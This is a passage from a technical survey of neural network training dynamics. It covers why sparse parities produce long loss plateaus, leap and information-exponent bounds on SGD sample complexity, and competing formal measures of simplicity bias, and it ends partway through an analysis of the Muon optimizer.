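where $\mathbf 1(\cdot)$ is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 otherwise. If $i$ belongs to $S$, the factor $x_i$ cancels one of the signs in $y$ and leaves a product of $k-1$ signs. Otherwise it leaves a product of $k+1$ signs. For even $k$ and odd $d$, the push is of order $d^{-(k-1)/2}$ on relevant weights and only $d^{-(k+1)/2}$ on the others. Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap.

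With $k=4$ and $d=101$, the two pushes are about 0.0004 and 0.00001. Each example contributes 0, 1 or $-1$ to the average, so it takes about three million examples for the noise to shrink to the size of the larger push.

### Steady progress while the loss is flat

Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on parities with up to 30 inputs and $k$ up to 4. With the best of four learning rates, at least a fifth of runs solved the task within 100,000 steps, although the narrowest networks and a simplified transformer reached that rate only with batches of at least 16 examples. In almost every design, the error stayed flat for a long time and then dropped.

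A flat curve suggests that SGD wanders at random until it happens to find $S$. Several observations count against this:

- In a million runs, none succeeded much sooner than the typical run. A random search would sometimes be lucky early.
- The waiting time depended mostly on the initial weights, and little on which examples the network saw.
- Widening the network stopped helping beyond some point, whereas many random searches in parallel would keep getting faster.

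The largest change in any of the network's weights since the start of training grew steadily throughout the plateau, and it behaved differently when the network trained on pure noise.

An idealized network shows why steady growth can produce a sudden drop. It multiplies $k$ linear functions, each of which takes its own block of inputs with one relevant sign in it. If all weights start at 1, the relevant weights obey

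$$\frac{dw}{dt}=w^{k-1},$$

the same law as a deep chain with $k$ small layers, while the other weights stay put. With $k=4$ and blocks of 25 inputs, a relevant weight has to reach about 5 to match the typical combined effect of the other 24. By then about 96% of the time to zero error has passed. Barak and colleagues prove that for $k\ge3$, the share of time that gradient flow spends at an error of 49% or more approaches 100% as the blocks grow.

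For ordinary two-layer networks, their proof needs special initial weights and batches of about $d^k$ examples. A single step on a batch that large reveals $S$, so this theorem doesn't explain the plateaus in small-batch runs.

### Staircase functions

Adding terms to a parity can make it much easier to learn. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compared two functions of three unknown signs $z_1,z_2,z_3$ among the $d$ inputs:

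$$h_1=z_1z_2z_3,\qquad h_2=z_1+z_1z_2+z_1z_2z_3.$$

The second is a staircase function, in which each term is the previous term multiplied by one new sign. This helps because a product of $k$ signs pushes each of a neuron's relevant weights by an amount roughly proportional to the product of the other $k-1$ weights. Initial weights are about $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.01 if $d=10{,}000$. The table gives the order of magnitude of each push.

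| Weight | $h_1$ at the start | $h_2$ at the start | $h_2$ once $w_1$ is large | $h_2$ once $w_1$ and $w_2$ are large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ | 0.0001 | 1 | – | – |
| $w_2$ | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1 | – |
| $w_3$ | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1 |

With $h_2$, each sign the network learns makes the next one visible. With $h_1$, it has to find all three at once.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, turned this into a general measure, the leap. Write the target as a sum of products, and let $S_i$ be the set of signs in the $i$-th term. Then

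$$\mathrm{Leap}(h)=\min_{\text{orderings}}\;\max_i\;\bigl|S_i\setminus(S_1\cup\dots\cup S_{i-1})\bigr|.$$

The leap is the largest number of new signs that any term adds when the terms are ordered to make this number as small as possible. It is 1 for $h_2$ and for $z_1+z_2+z_3+z_4+z_1z_2z_3z_4$, 2 for $z_1+z_1z_2+z_3z_4$, and 3 for $h_1$. With Gaussian inputs, the terms are products of Hermite polynomials, and a factor $\mathrm{He}_k$ of a new coordinate counts $k$ times.

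### What is proved about training time

The main conjecture of the 2023 paper is that SGD with a new example at every step needs about

$$d^{\max(\mathrm{Leap}-1,\,1)}$$

steps, up to logarithmic factors. It concerns fully connected networks whose initial weights favour no direction, and targets that depend on a fixed number of coordinates. It also excludes a negligible set of coefficients, since some symmetric functions of leap 1 are harder than their leap suggests.

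| Target | Leap | Examples for SGD | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1+z_1z_2+z_1z_2z_3$ | 1 | $d$ | Proved for wide two-layer networks outside the kernel regime |
| $z_1z_2z_3$ | 3 | $d^2$ | For the same networks, proved that order $d$ is too few. The figure $d^2$ is proved for Gaussian inputs and a modified SGD, and conjectured for ordinary SGD on random signs |

For $d=1{,}000$ and ignoring constants, one target needs a thousand examples and the other needs a million. Kernel methods need about a billion for either target, because the number of examples they need depends on the degree.

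The modified SGD trains the hidden weights before the output weights and prevents the hidden weights from growing too large. Abbe and colleagues also proved lower bounds for methods that measure only noisy correlations with the label, but SGD on single examples is not such a method. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes a further supporting result by Kou and colleagues, in which a version of SGD that uses only the sign of each gradient entry learns a product of $k$ signs in about $\log d$ steps, with batches of about $d^{k-1}$ examples.

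Ordinary SGD does show the predicted stages in simulations. With 100 inputs and 300 neurons, Abbe and colleagues trained both layers together on

$$z_1+z_1z_2\cdots z_5+z_1z_2\cdots z_9+z_1z_2\cdots z_{14}.$$

The network learned the terms in this order, with a plateau before each of the longer products. On another target, which had leap 3, the stages became more distinct as $d$ rose from 50 to 400.

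In the leap account, the length of each plateau depends on how many new signs the next term adds, so later plateaus aren't always longer. For $z_1z_2z_3+z_1z_2z_3z_4$, the longest plateau should come first, because the first term involves three new signs and the second adds only one. Abbe and colleagues proved the separate stage times only for increasing leaps, and only by adjusting the step size between stages.

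Targets that don't resemble parities can also have a leap above 1. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) studies one such target, the sum of two ReLU neurons. The direction midway between the two neurons has leap 1, and the direction that separates them has leap 2. A network therefore learns the midway direction early and the separating direction later, a delay similar to those Saad and Solla analysed in 1995.

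### The information exponent

For single-index targets, the corresponding measure is the information exponent, which Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, introduced. With Gaussian inputs, it is the degree of the first nonzero Hermite coefficient of the link function after the constant:

$$p=\min\{k\ge1:\varphi_k\neq0\}.$$

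The exponent is 1 for the ReLU, 2 for $|z|$ and 3 for $\mathrm{He}_3$. It can differ from the degree of a polynomial. For example, $z^3$ has exponent 1 because it equals $3\,\mathrm{He}_1+\sqrt6\,\mathrm{He}_3$.

Suppose one neuron with alignment $s$ to the hidden direction learns such a target. While $s$ is small, the loss falls in proportion to $s^p$, so gradient flow gives $ds/dt\propto s^{p-1}$. From a start of $s\approx1/\sqrt d$, the escape takes a time of order one for $p=1$, $\log d$ for $p=2$ and $d^{(p-2)/2}$ for $p\ge3$. Noise forces SGD to take steps no larger than about $d^{-p/2}$ in the last case, so the number of steps is about

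$$d^{(p-2)/2}\cdot d^{p/2}=d^{p-1}.$$

Ben Arous and colleagues proved thresholds of this size, apart from logarithmic factors. SGD needs $d$ examples for $p=1$, $d\log d$ for $p=2$ and $d^{p-1}$ for $p\ge3$. Once the alignment is clearly above zero, about $d$ more examples are enough. For $p\ge2$ and large $d$, SGD therefore uses almost all its data during the initial search. The information exponent describes only this first escape, while leap also applies to every later stage.

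Many lower bounds in this area assume adversarially chosen noise, which does not resemble real gradient noise. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) proves without this assumption that ordinary single-example SGD needs at least about $d^{\max(p-1,1)}$ examples, for a broad class of networks with well-behaved gradients. While the alignment is small, noise dominates the gradient and the weights move roughly like a random walk, which keeps the alignment near $1/\sqrt d$.

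### The algorithm's share of the cost

These exponents describe SGD that uses each example once. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, showed that taking a second step on the same batch can remove most of the slowdown. In simulations with 5,000 inputs and batches of 15,000 examples, a network learning $\mathrm{He}_3$ aligned with the hidden direction after two steps on one batch, but learned nothing when each step used a fresh batch.

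The first weight update includes a multiple of $y\,x$ for each example, so when the network sees the same example again, the neuron's input $w\cdot x$ has shifted in proportion to $y$. The second gradient already has a factor of $y$, and this shift adds terms in $y^2$, $y^3$ and higher powers. For $y=\mathrm{He}_3(z)$, the average of $y\,z$ is zero but the average of $y^3z$ is about 22, so the direction can be recovered from the cube of the label.

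This disproved a conjecture by Abbe and colleagues that reuse could lower the number of examples only to about $d^{\max(\mathrm{Leap}/2,\,1)}$. But if the target is even, as $\mathrm{He}_4$ is, every function of the label is also even and so has no linear part. Dandi and colleagues prove that no finite number of steps on batches of order $d$ finds the direction of such a target. Transforming the label doesn't help with sparse parity either, because when $y=\pm1$ every function of $y$ has the form $a+by$. Reuse can still reduce the number of examples needed for parity, since Barak and colleagues trained networks on it with far fewer than $d^k$ examples and saw grokking.

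*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) defines the generative exponent $p_*$ as the smallest information exponent that can be achieved by applying any function to the label, so $p_*\le p$. For example, if the label is $z$ times independent noise with mean zero, its average given $z$ is always zero, so $p$ is infinite. The squared label has an average proportional to $z^2$, which gives $p_*=2$.

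Damian and colleagues prove that about $d^{\max(1,\,p_*/2)}$ examples are enough for an efficient algorithm. They also give evidence that efficient algorithms of two broad types can't succeed with fewer, although exhaustive search would need only about $d$ examples. Some smooth link functions have arbitrarily large $p_*$, so part of the difficulty comes from the target.

The learning rate determines which exponent applies. Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, found that the term with $y^k$ is multiplied by $(\eta d)^{k-1}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate of the first step on a batch. If $\eta$ is far below $1/d$, the higher powers become negligible and the number of examples needed returns to $d^{p-1}$. If $\eta$ is large enough, training that reuses batches needs only about $d$ examples for any polynomial link function, up to logarithmic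 factors. They obtained a similar gain without reuse by updating the output weights at a high learning rate before each update of the hidden weights. Theories based on gradient flow, which assume vanishing steps, can therefore predict much longer plateaus than networks trained with larger steps have.

Other recent results change the data or the method:

- *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (2026) trains on a random walk, in which successive inputs share many of their signs. If one sign flips and the label changes, that sign must belong to $S$. A two-layer ReLU network can then learn any parity of fixed size in a number of steps proportional to $d$, with batches of at least order $d$.
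- *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) finds a saving from reuse on even targets. Transforming the label can't account for it, because the exponent of those targets stays at 2 or more.
- In *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions* (2025), a kernel method that repeatedly reweights its inputs outperformed neural networks on $x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3x_4$, a target of leap 2, with 100 inputs.
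- *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) reports that strong noise can make a target hard for efficient algorithms even when its generative exponent is low.

### Expressing a parity and discovering it

A network that can express a parity may still be too narrow to learn it during training. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) measures this difference using the effective width $R$ of a hidden layer, which is the smallest number of functions whose combinations approximate every neuron's output to within a chosen error. A thousand nearly identical neurons have an effective width of about 1. The number of effective units, by contrast, depends only on the network's final output. If the output weights are all zero, the network has no effective units, but its hidden layer can still have a large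 effective width.

In their model, the learner receives each gradient with an error of up to $\tau$, and it leaves the hidden weights unchanged if all the gradients it receives are zero. A counting argument shows why the learner needs a wide network. If a function has average square 1, its squared correlations with all parities add up to at most 1. One gradient can therefore exceed $\tau$ for at most $1/\tau^2$ parities.

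With $d=100$ and $k=4$ there are 3,921,225 possible parities. If $\tau=0.1$, each gradient reveals at most 100 of them, so the network needs at least 39,000 distinct gradients to cover them all. Each neuron supplies 100 gradients, one per input weight, so the network needs about 390 distinct neurons, although it can express the target parity with only a handful.

Extending the argument from counting neurons to effective width costs some precision. For smooth activation functions, Singh and colleagues prove that the initial width must be at least of order $d^{k-2}\tau^2$. They get a sharper result by making all the weights positive before measuring the width, since flipping the sign of a weight doesn't change how strongly the gradients respond to a parity. The critical value of this unsigned width is

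$$R\approx d^{k-1}\tau^2,$$

up to logarithmic factors. Whether the extra factor of $d$ also applies to ordinary effective width is an open question.

To show that this width is enough, they connect each neuron to only $q$ inputs. The useful gradient is then of order $q^{-(k-1)/2}$, but covering every possible $S$ takes about $(d/q)^{k-1}\log d$ neurons. For $k=3$ and $d=100$, a few neurons suffice if each is connected to nearly all the inputs, but the useful gradient is only about 0.01. With 10 inputs per neuron, it rises to about 0.1, so the gradient can be computed less precisely, but the network needs several hundred neurons.

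Training time can replace width in turn. Averaging a gradient over $N$ fresh examples reduces its error to about $1/\sqrt N$, so setting $\tau^2=1/N$ gives

$$N R\approx d^{k-1}.$$

A narrow network then needs about $d^{k-1}$ examples, the same number that leap predicts for a parity. This step is heuristic because it assumes the hidden layer barely changes while evidence accumulates.

Singh and colleagues tested the trade-off on parities of three signs among $d$ inputs, with $d$ from 5 to 11. They summed the network's effective width over the training steps it took to reach a given accuracy. Dividing this sum by $d^2$ brought the results for different $d$ close together, as the theory predicts. The support is modest because $d$ only about doubled and their estimate of effective width is an upper bound that may be loose.

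With 10 inputs, networks with a larger average width fitted the training data sooner, but beyond a certain width they took longer to do well on test data. Singh and colleagues suggest that in networks this wide, the output weights fit the examples so quickly that little error remains to train the hidden weights.

A network may therefore need a more complex representation on the way to a simple one. During the plateau, its output can be almost constant while its hidden layer computes a much wider range of functions than the final solution needs. But a network can also keep its effective width low and train for longer. In the experiments, networks with small initial weights solved the task with little or no temporary rise in effective width.

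## What "simpler" could mean formally

The claim that networks learn simple functions first has no definite meaning until someone chooses a measure of simplicity. For example, a parity of three signs has a short description, but networks learn it slowly. This contradicts the claim if "simple" means having a short description, but agrees with it if "simple" means having a low polynomial degree. Defining simple functions as the ones networks learn first would make the claim true by definition.

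### The circularity problem

If we call a function simple because networks learn it early, then the claim that networks learn simple functions first is true by definition, and no experiment could refute it. Few researchers would propose this definition openly, but it is easy to slip into a version of it after seeing the results, because we can nearly always find some sense in which whatever the network learned first was simpler. Biderman and colleagues argue that theories of training should be judged mainly by their predictions about results that nobody has seen yet.

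A useful measure of simplicity has to meet three requirements:

- It ranks targets before training. Nobody should have to train the network to find out which of two targets counts as simpler.
- Researchers can estimate it on a half-trained network as well as on a target, because the claim concerns the functions that a network computes along the way. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) points out that several earlier measures, such as how linear the decision boundary is, work only with carefully controlled datasets.
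- It predicts the order of learning on new tasks, including tasks on which other measures predict a different order.

Some measures of simplicity come from theories of training: the number of effective units that could express a function, the kernel eigenvalues of its components, the leap in newly needed inputs, and the effective width of the hidden layer. All except the leap depend on the network as well as the target. The measures below do not come from any theory of training.

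### Degree, sensitivity and slope

When the inputs are $n$ signs, every function of them has exactly one expansion of the form

$$f(x)=\sum_{S}\hat f(S)\prod_{i\in S}x_i,$$

where $S$ runs over all sets of inputs. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) defines the Fourier degree of $f$ as the size of the largest set whose coefficient $\hat f(S)$ is not zero. No input appears squared, because $x_i^2=1$.

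Degree ignores the size of the coefficients, so a minute three-way interaction counts as much as a dominant one. Average sensitivity avoids this problem. The sensitivity of $f$ at an input is the number of signs that would change the output if flipped one at a time, and its average runs over all inputs. If the outputs are signs too, *The Banach-Butterfly Invariant* (2026) gives the formula

$$I(f)=\sum_S |S|\,\hat f(S)^2.$$

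The squared coefficients add up to 1, so average sensitivity is the average degree of the terms, weighted by their squared coefficients. The majority vote of three signs, for example, equals $\tfrac12(x_1+x_2+x_3-x_1x_2x_3)$. Its degree is 3, but its average sensitivity is 1.5. A third option is to use the lowest degree of any polynomial whose sign gives the answer. Majority then has degree 1, as *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) notes, because it is the sign of a sum.

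For real-valued inputs, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2022), in *Why neural networks find simple solutions*, define geometric complexity as the average squared slope over a dataset $D$:

$$\frac1{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\lVert\nabla_x f(x)\rVert^2.$$

The gradient here is with respect to the input, not the weights. In a classifier, $f$ is the output before the last activation function. Geometric complexity is zero for a constant function and equals the sum of squared coefficients for a linear one.

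Slope, sensitivity and degree are more closely related than their definitions suggest. Flipping a sign moves the input by 2 and changes a $\pm1$ output by either 0 or 2, so the squared slope is 1 if the flip matters and 0 if it doesn't. *On Graphs and the Gotsman-Linial Conjecture for d = 2* (2017) relies on the same fact. Average sensitivity is therefore an average squared slope. Similarly, a function $\varphi$ of one Gaussian variable with Hermite coefficients $\varphi_k$ satisfies

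$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\varphi'(z)^2\bigr]=\sum_k k\,\varphi_k^2,$$

which is again a weighted sum of degrees.

Slope is a flawed measure of progress through training because it depends on the scale of the output. Doubling the output quadruples geometric complexity. Dherin and colleagues found that standard initial weights give a function close to zero, so geometric complexity has to rise when the network fits any target that varies, whatever it learns first. Complexity also grew when they trained a large network to fit ten points on a parabola, but that growth is weak evidence of simplicity bias over training. The length of the network's curve is more informative, because the curve seemed to stay about as short as its remaining error allowed.

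Average sensitivity may also be a poor measure of simplicity for language models. A function with low average sensitivity depends mostly on a limited number of inputs, but the known upper bound on that number grows exponentially with the sensitivity. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) argues that this bound is too loose to explain real models, in which a few tokens, especially the first and last, have most of the influence.

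### Frequency and linear pieces

For images, "frequency" can mean image frequency, which is how finely brightness varies across a picture, or function frequency, which is how rapidly the network's output varies as the picture changes. Spectral bias concerns function frequency, which is closely tied to slope, since the wave $\sin(\omega z)$ has an average squared slope of $\omega^2/2$ over a whole number of cycles.

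*Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) estimates function frequency in image networks by blending one test image into another in 50 to 100 small steps, recording the network's output at each step, and computing the share of the output's Fourier content at high frequencies. On CIFAR-10, this share rose during training when the two images came from different classes and fell when they came from the same class. On ImageNet, it also rose between classes, but within classes it fell for some architectures and rose more slowly for others. A network's function can therefore become more complex in one region of the input space while becoming simpler in another, and a single average would hide this.

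Another option is to count the linear pieces, joined at kinks, that make up a ReLU network's function. More pieces allow a more intricate shape. Dherin and colleagues object that this count ignores the data, so pieces in regions with no examples matter as much as the rest. The count also doesn't account for how sharp the kinks are.

### Which statistics of the data matter

The distributional simplicity bias requires a measure of simplicity that depends on the data. For a target, we can use the lowest order of statistic that carries information about the label, meaning the smallest number of inputs whose product correlates with it. For a partly trained network, researchers change the higher-order statistics of the data and check whether the network's outputs change, as Belrose and colleagues did with images.

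Unlike degree, this order can change while the function stays the same. An example is the product of two independent signs, $y=x_1x_2$. If each sign is equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, neither correlates with $y$, and the lowest informative order is 2. If each sign instead has mean 0.5, the covariance of $x_1$ with $y$ is $0.5-0.5^3=0.375$, so the order drops to 1. The function has degree 2 in both cases. Biderman and colleagues likewise treat spectral bias and the distributional simplicity bias as separate claims.

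### Description length

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest computer program that computes it. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount, which can matter a lot for short programs. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so researchers use substitutes.

For functions of a few bits, one can measure simplicity by writing the outputs for all inputs as a single string and seeing how well it compresses. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) uses Lempel–Ziv complexity, which counts how many pieces are needed to build the string when each piece can copy earlier text and add one symbol. The paper cites evidence that this count correlates well with the number of operations in a Boolean formula and with the critical sample ratio.

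Such a correlation can hold for most functions and still fail for an important one. Full parity, the product of all the inputs, has the highest possible average sensitivity, but its string splits into few pieces. The second half of the string is the first half with every sign reversed, and both halves of that reversed copy already occur earlier, so each doubling adds at most about two pieces. For 30 inputs, that gives about 60 pieces, compared with roughly 36 million for a random string of the same length.

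Description length can also take account of how well a rule fits the data. A two-part code describes a set of labels by first stating a model and then correcting its predictions:

$$\text{total length}=L(p)+\sum_{i=1}^{N}-\log_2 p(y_i\mid x_i).$$

Here $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to state the model $p$, and the sum is the number of bits needed to encode the labels given its predictions. The model is stated only once, but the extra bits due to poor predictions grow with the number of examples $N$. Suppose one rule can be stated in 100 bits and its predictions add 0.3 extra bits per example, while another needs 1,000 bits and adds 0.05. The total is shorter with the first rule below 3,600 examples and with the second above that.

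*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) tested whether networks choose features this way. The networks had to decide whether a handwritten digit was less than or greater than 5. The digit's colour was an easy but less reliable clue. A watermark in the last column of pixels was more reliable, but using it required memorizing many patterns. The theory predicted that, as the training set grew, networks would switch from colour to shape in one version of the task, and from shape to watermark in the other.

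Marty and colleagues trained new networks on datasets of many sizes. They shuffled one feature at a time across the test images and measured the loss of accuracy to find out which feature a network relied on. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Adding noise to the colour made the networks switch to shape earlier, and adding more watermark patterns delayed the switch to the watermark. The networks switched gradually, although the theory predicts a sudden change.

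Their estimate of $L(p)$ brings back the circularity problem. They trained a network on data in which only one feature was informative and added up its extra loss on new examples until it had learned the feature. They call a model simple if it can be "learned quickly". Learning curves for separate features did correctly predict which feature a network would use when several were available, but this doesn't show that networks prefer programs that are short by a measure independent of learning speed. The result also concerns how finished networks change with dataset size, not how one network changes during training.

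### Seven targets compared

The table gives these measures for seven targets with 30 inputs. The inputs are independent Gaussians with variance 1 for the first four targets and random signs for the last three. Each target except the constant has an average squared output of 1. The linear map has 30 outputs, the quadratic neuron computes $\mathrm{He}_2(u\cdot x)$, and the sine wave is $\sqrt2\sin(20\,u\cdot x)$, where $u$ is a unit vector. For random labels, a separate coin flip sets the label of each of the $2^{30}$ possible inputs.

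The description lengths are rough. They allow 10 bits for each adjustable number and leave out fixed instructions such as "multiply these signs".

| Target | Degree | Average squared slope, or sensitivity | Linear pieces | Lowest informative order | Description (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Rank-10 linear map | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5,000 |
| One quadratic neuron | 2 | 2 | Infinite | 2 | 300 |
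| Fast sine wave | Infinite | 400 | Infinite | 1, but negligible | 310 |
| Parity of 3 of 30 bits | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Parity of all 30 bits | 30 | 30 | At most 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Random labels | 30 | 15 | Very many | 1, but negligible | 1 billion |

Ranking functions by frequency gives much the same order as the slope column, because rapid variation produces steep slopes. For functions of signs, the number of signs multiplied together in each product serves as the frequency.

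Description length and sensitivity disagree most sharply on full parity. Its description is very short because it uses every input bit, whereas a parity of three bits also has to specify which three. But *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) notes that full parity has the highest possible sensitivity, because flipping any bit changes the answer. By this measure it is twice as complex as random labels, where a flip changes the answer only half the time.

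The linear map, by contrast, has the lowest degree of any target except the constant, but it takes 500 numbers to specify, so its description is far longer than the sine wave's. The quadratic neuron also has a low degree, but no finite number of linear pieces can reproduce it.

For the sine wave, the answer depends on which degree one uses. Its lowest degree is 1, its average degree is 400, and it has no highest degree. Its information exponent is 1 because it has a linear part, and this normally means that SGD finds the hidden direction easily. But the correlation between the wave and $u\cdot x$ is below $10^{-85}$, which is too small for any training run to use. Exponents describe how the amount of training needed grows with the input dimension, and they leave out constant factors like this one.

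The rankings by degree and slope fit the results in earlier sections. Rubruck and colleagues found that networks often learn the best constant first. In several settings, networks learn linear parts before those of higher degree, and they learn sparse parities only after a long plateau. Description length doesn't fit these results, since it ranks both parities as far simpler than the linear map. Changing the programming language could reverse a difference of a few bits, but it is unlikely to close a gap of several thousand.

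But no measure that depends only on the target can be right in every case. In *Learning High-Degree Parities*, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) studied full parity in two-layer ReLU networks. If all hidden weights start at $+1$ or $-1$, gradient descent learns it in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the number of inputs. If the initial weights are drawn from a Gaussian distribution, they prove that noisy gradient descent stays close to random guessing for any polynomial number of steps.

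With weights of $\pm1$, a neuron's input is $w\cdot x=n-2q$, where $q$ is the number of coordinates of $x$ whose sign differs from that of their weight. Whether $q$ is even or odd determines the parity of all the coordinates, up to a sign fixed for each neuron. Every neuron's input therefore encodes the parity before training, and training only has to combine the neurons. This pattern is less clear with Gaussian weights.

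A better measure would therefore have to include the initial weights, and probably the architecture and optimizer as well. The more a measure includes about the network and its training, the better it can predict the order of learning, but a measure that includes everything amounts to running the training.

### Rotating the inputs

A thought experiment can rule out some measures for a given kind of network without any training. Take a fully connected network and apply the same rotation $U$ to every input, in both training and testing. The first layer computes $Wx$. If we replace $x$ by $Ux$ and $W$ by $WU^\top$, the result is the same:

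$$(WU^\top)(Ux)=Wx.$$

The gradient for the first layer rotates in the same way, so the original run and the rotated run stay matched at every step. If the initial weights are independent Gaussians with equal variance, $WU^\top$ has the same distribution as $W$, so rotating the data doesn't change the distribution of loss curves and predictions. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) shows this for SGD, with or without momentum and a penalty on the squared weights. *On the non-universality of deep learning* (2022) proves the same symmetry.

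Such a rotation doesn't preserve image frequency. A broad band of light and a fine checkerboard are two directions in the space of images, and a rotation can swap them. So if a fully connected network trained this way learns coarse patterns first on photographs, the reason must be something that rotates along with the data, such as the large variance of coarse patterns in natural images, rather than coarseness itself. The number of relevant input coordinates also changes under rotation, while polynomial degree, average squared slope and function frequency do not.

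Experiments on convolutional networks are consistent with an effect of variance. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues added label noise that varied along different image directions and found that CIFAR-10 networks fitted it most easily along low-frequency directions. They couldn't tell whether this came from the data or the architecture. *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification* (Lin, Gao and Sang, 2022) reports that the order of learning depends mainly on how strong each image frequency is in the dataset (its spectral density).

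The argument does not apply to convolutional networks, because they combine neighbouring pixels and a rotation scrambles which pixels are neighbours. Li and colleagues describe a task in which the label depends on whether the first or second half of the inputs has the larger sum of squares. Any method whose result is unaffected by rotating the inputs needs on the order of $d^2$ examples to learn this task, while the number a small convolutional network needs does not grow with $d$.

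Adam also breaks the symmetry, because it scales the step for each weight separately. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) reports an experiment on a model that represents a matrix as a product of two smaller ones. Rotating the internal coordinates changed the matrix Adam found by about a third of its size, but left the result of gradient descent unchanged up to rounding error. In *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025) rotated the data of a two-class task by less than six degrees. Adam learned a curved boundary on the original data and a straight one on the rotated data. A useful measure of simplicity for Adam may therefore have to depend on the choice of coordinates.

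### Random networks, finished networks and the path between them

"Simplicity bias" also refers to two other claims. One is that networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions. The other is that, among the functions that fit the training data, training tends to end at a simple one. Neither is about the order of learning. Evidence for either is often taken to support the claim that networks learn simpler functions first, but any of the three claims can be true without the others.

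*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* reports that random networks are more likely to compute a given simple function than a given complex one. This doesn't mean that a random network usually computes a simple function. If there are $2^k$ functions of complexity $k$, each with probability proportional to $2^{-k}$, then each simple function is much more likely than each complex one, but the total probability is the same at every level of complexity.

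According to Belrose and colleagues, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2018) estimated how often each function appears among random networks that fit the training data perfectly. These frequencies correlated well with how often SGD found the same functions. But the random networks have no training history, so this result doesn't show which functions SGD passes through before it fits the data.

*SimBa* (2024), which proposes an architecture for reinforcement learning, scores an architecture's simplicity bias by the complexity of randomly initialized networks and infers that low complexity at the start leads to simpler functions after training. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution about this inference. Its experiments trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 from initial weights of different sizes. With SGD at a low learning rate,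 all the networks fitted over 99.5% of their training images, but test accuracy fell from 85.0% with the smallest initial weights to 58.6% with the largest. With a well-tuned version of SGD, the difference disappeared and accuracy was 94.2%. These figures measure accuracy, not complexity, but they suggest that the training method affects how much of a random network's bias survives.

Evidence from finished networks is similarly limited because it doesn't show the order in which they learned features. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes datasets in which a simple feature and several complex ones each predict the label perfectly. Shuffling the simple feature reduced trained networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex features did not lower it. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) reports that networks trained on photographs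 depend on only a few directions of the input. The order of learning could explain both results, since once a network has learned a simple feature that fits the data, little error remains to drive further learning. But the results would look the same if the networks had used complex features early on and then dropped them.

The complexity of a network's internal representations may sometimes rise during training and then fall as the network approaches its final solution, as it did in studies cited by Singh and colleagues.

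Testing whether a network learns simpler functions earlier in training requires checkpoints from the same run. To test whether training ends at a simple function, we need to compare the final function with others that fit the data equally well.

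## Training choices that change the order or stop it early

Most theories of simplicity bias describe plain gradient descent, but practitioners train most large networks with other optimizers. If changing only the optimizer changes the order in which a network learns parts of a task, then that order depends on the training recipe as well as the network.

### Muon moves every direction at the same speed

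A layer's weights usually form a matrix, and so does their gradient. The gradient's singular values determine how far a step of gradient descent moves the weights along each direction. Muon, an optimizer that Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, averages the gradient over recent steps and then sets all its nonzero singular values to about 1. Each step therefore moves the weights about as far along directions that had small singular values as along those that had large ones. Muon trains small language models much faster than earlier optimizers, and DeepSeek-V4's developers used it.

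*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analyses a simplified version of Muon that uses exact singular values and no averaging. With very small steps, this version becomes spectral gradient flow. The paper's result for two-layer linear networks builds on *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2025).

As in the standard linear-network solution, let $a$ and $b$ be the strengths of a component in the two layers, and $s$ its singular value. Gradient flow gives $da/dt=b(s-ab)$, which is tiny while $b$ is tiny. Spectral flow keeps the direction of the gradient but discards its size, so

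$$\frac{da}{dt}=\frac{db}{dt}=1\quad\text{while } ab<s.$$

From a start near zero, $a=b=t$, and the learned strength is $u(t)=\min(t^2,s)$. The component is complete at $t=\sqrt s$. For a task with $s=4$ and $s=1$, the formula gives:

| Time | Strong component (target 4) | Weak component (target 1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 7.31 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.50 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 1 | 1.53 |
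| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

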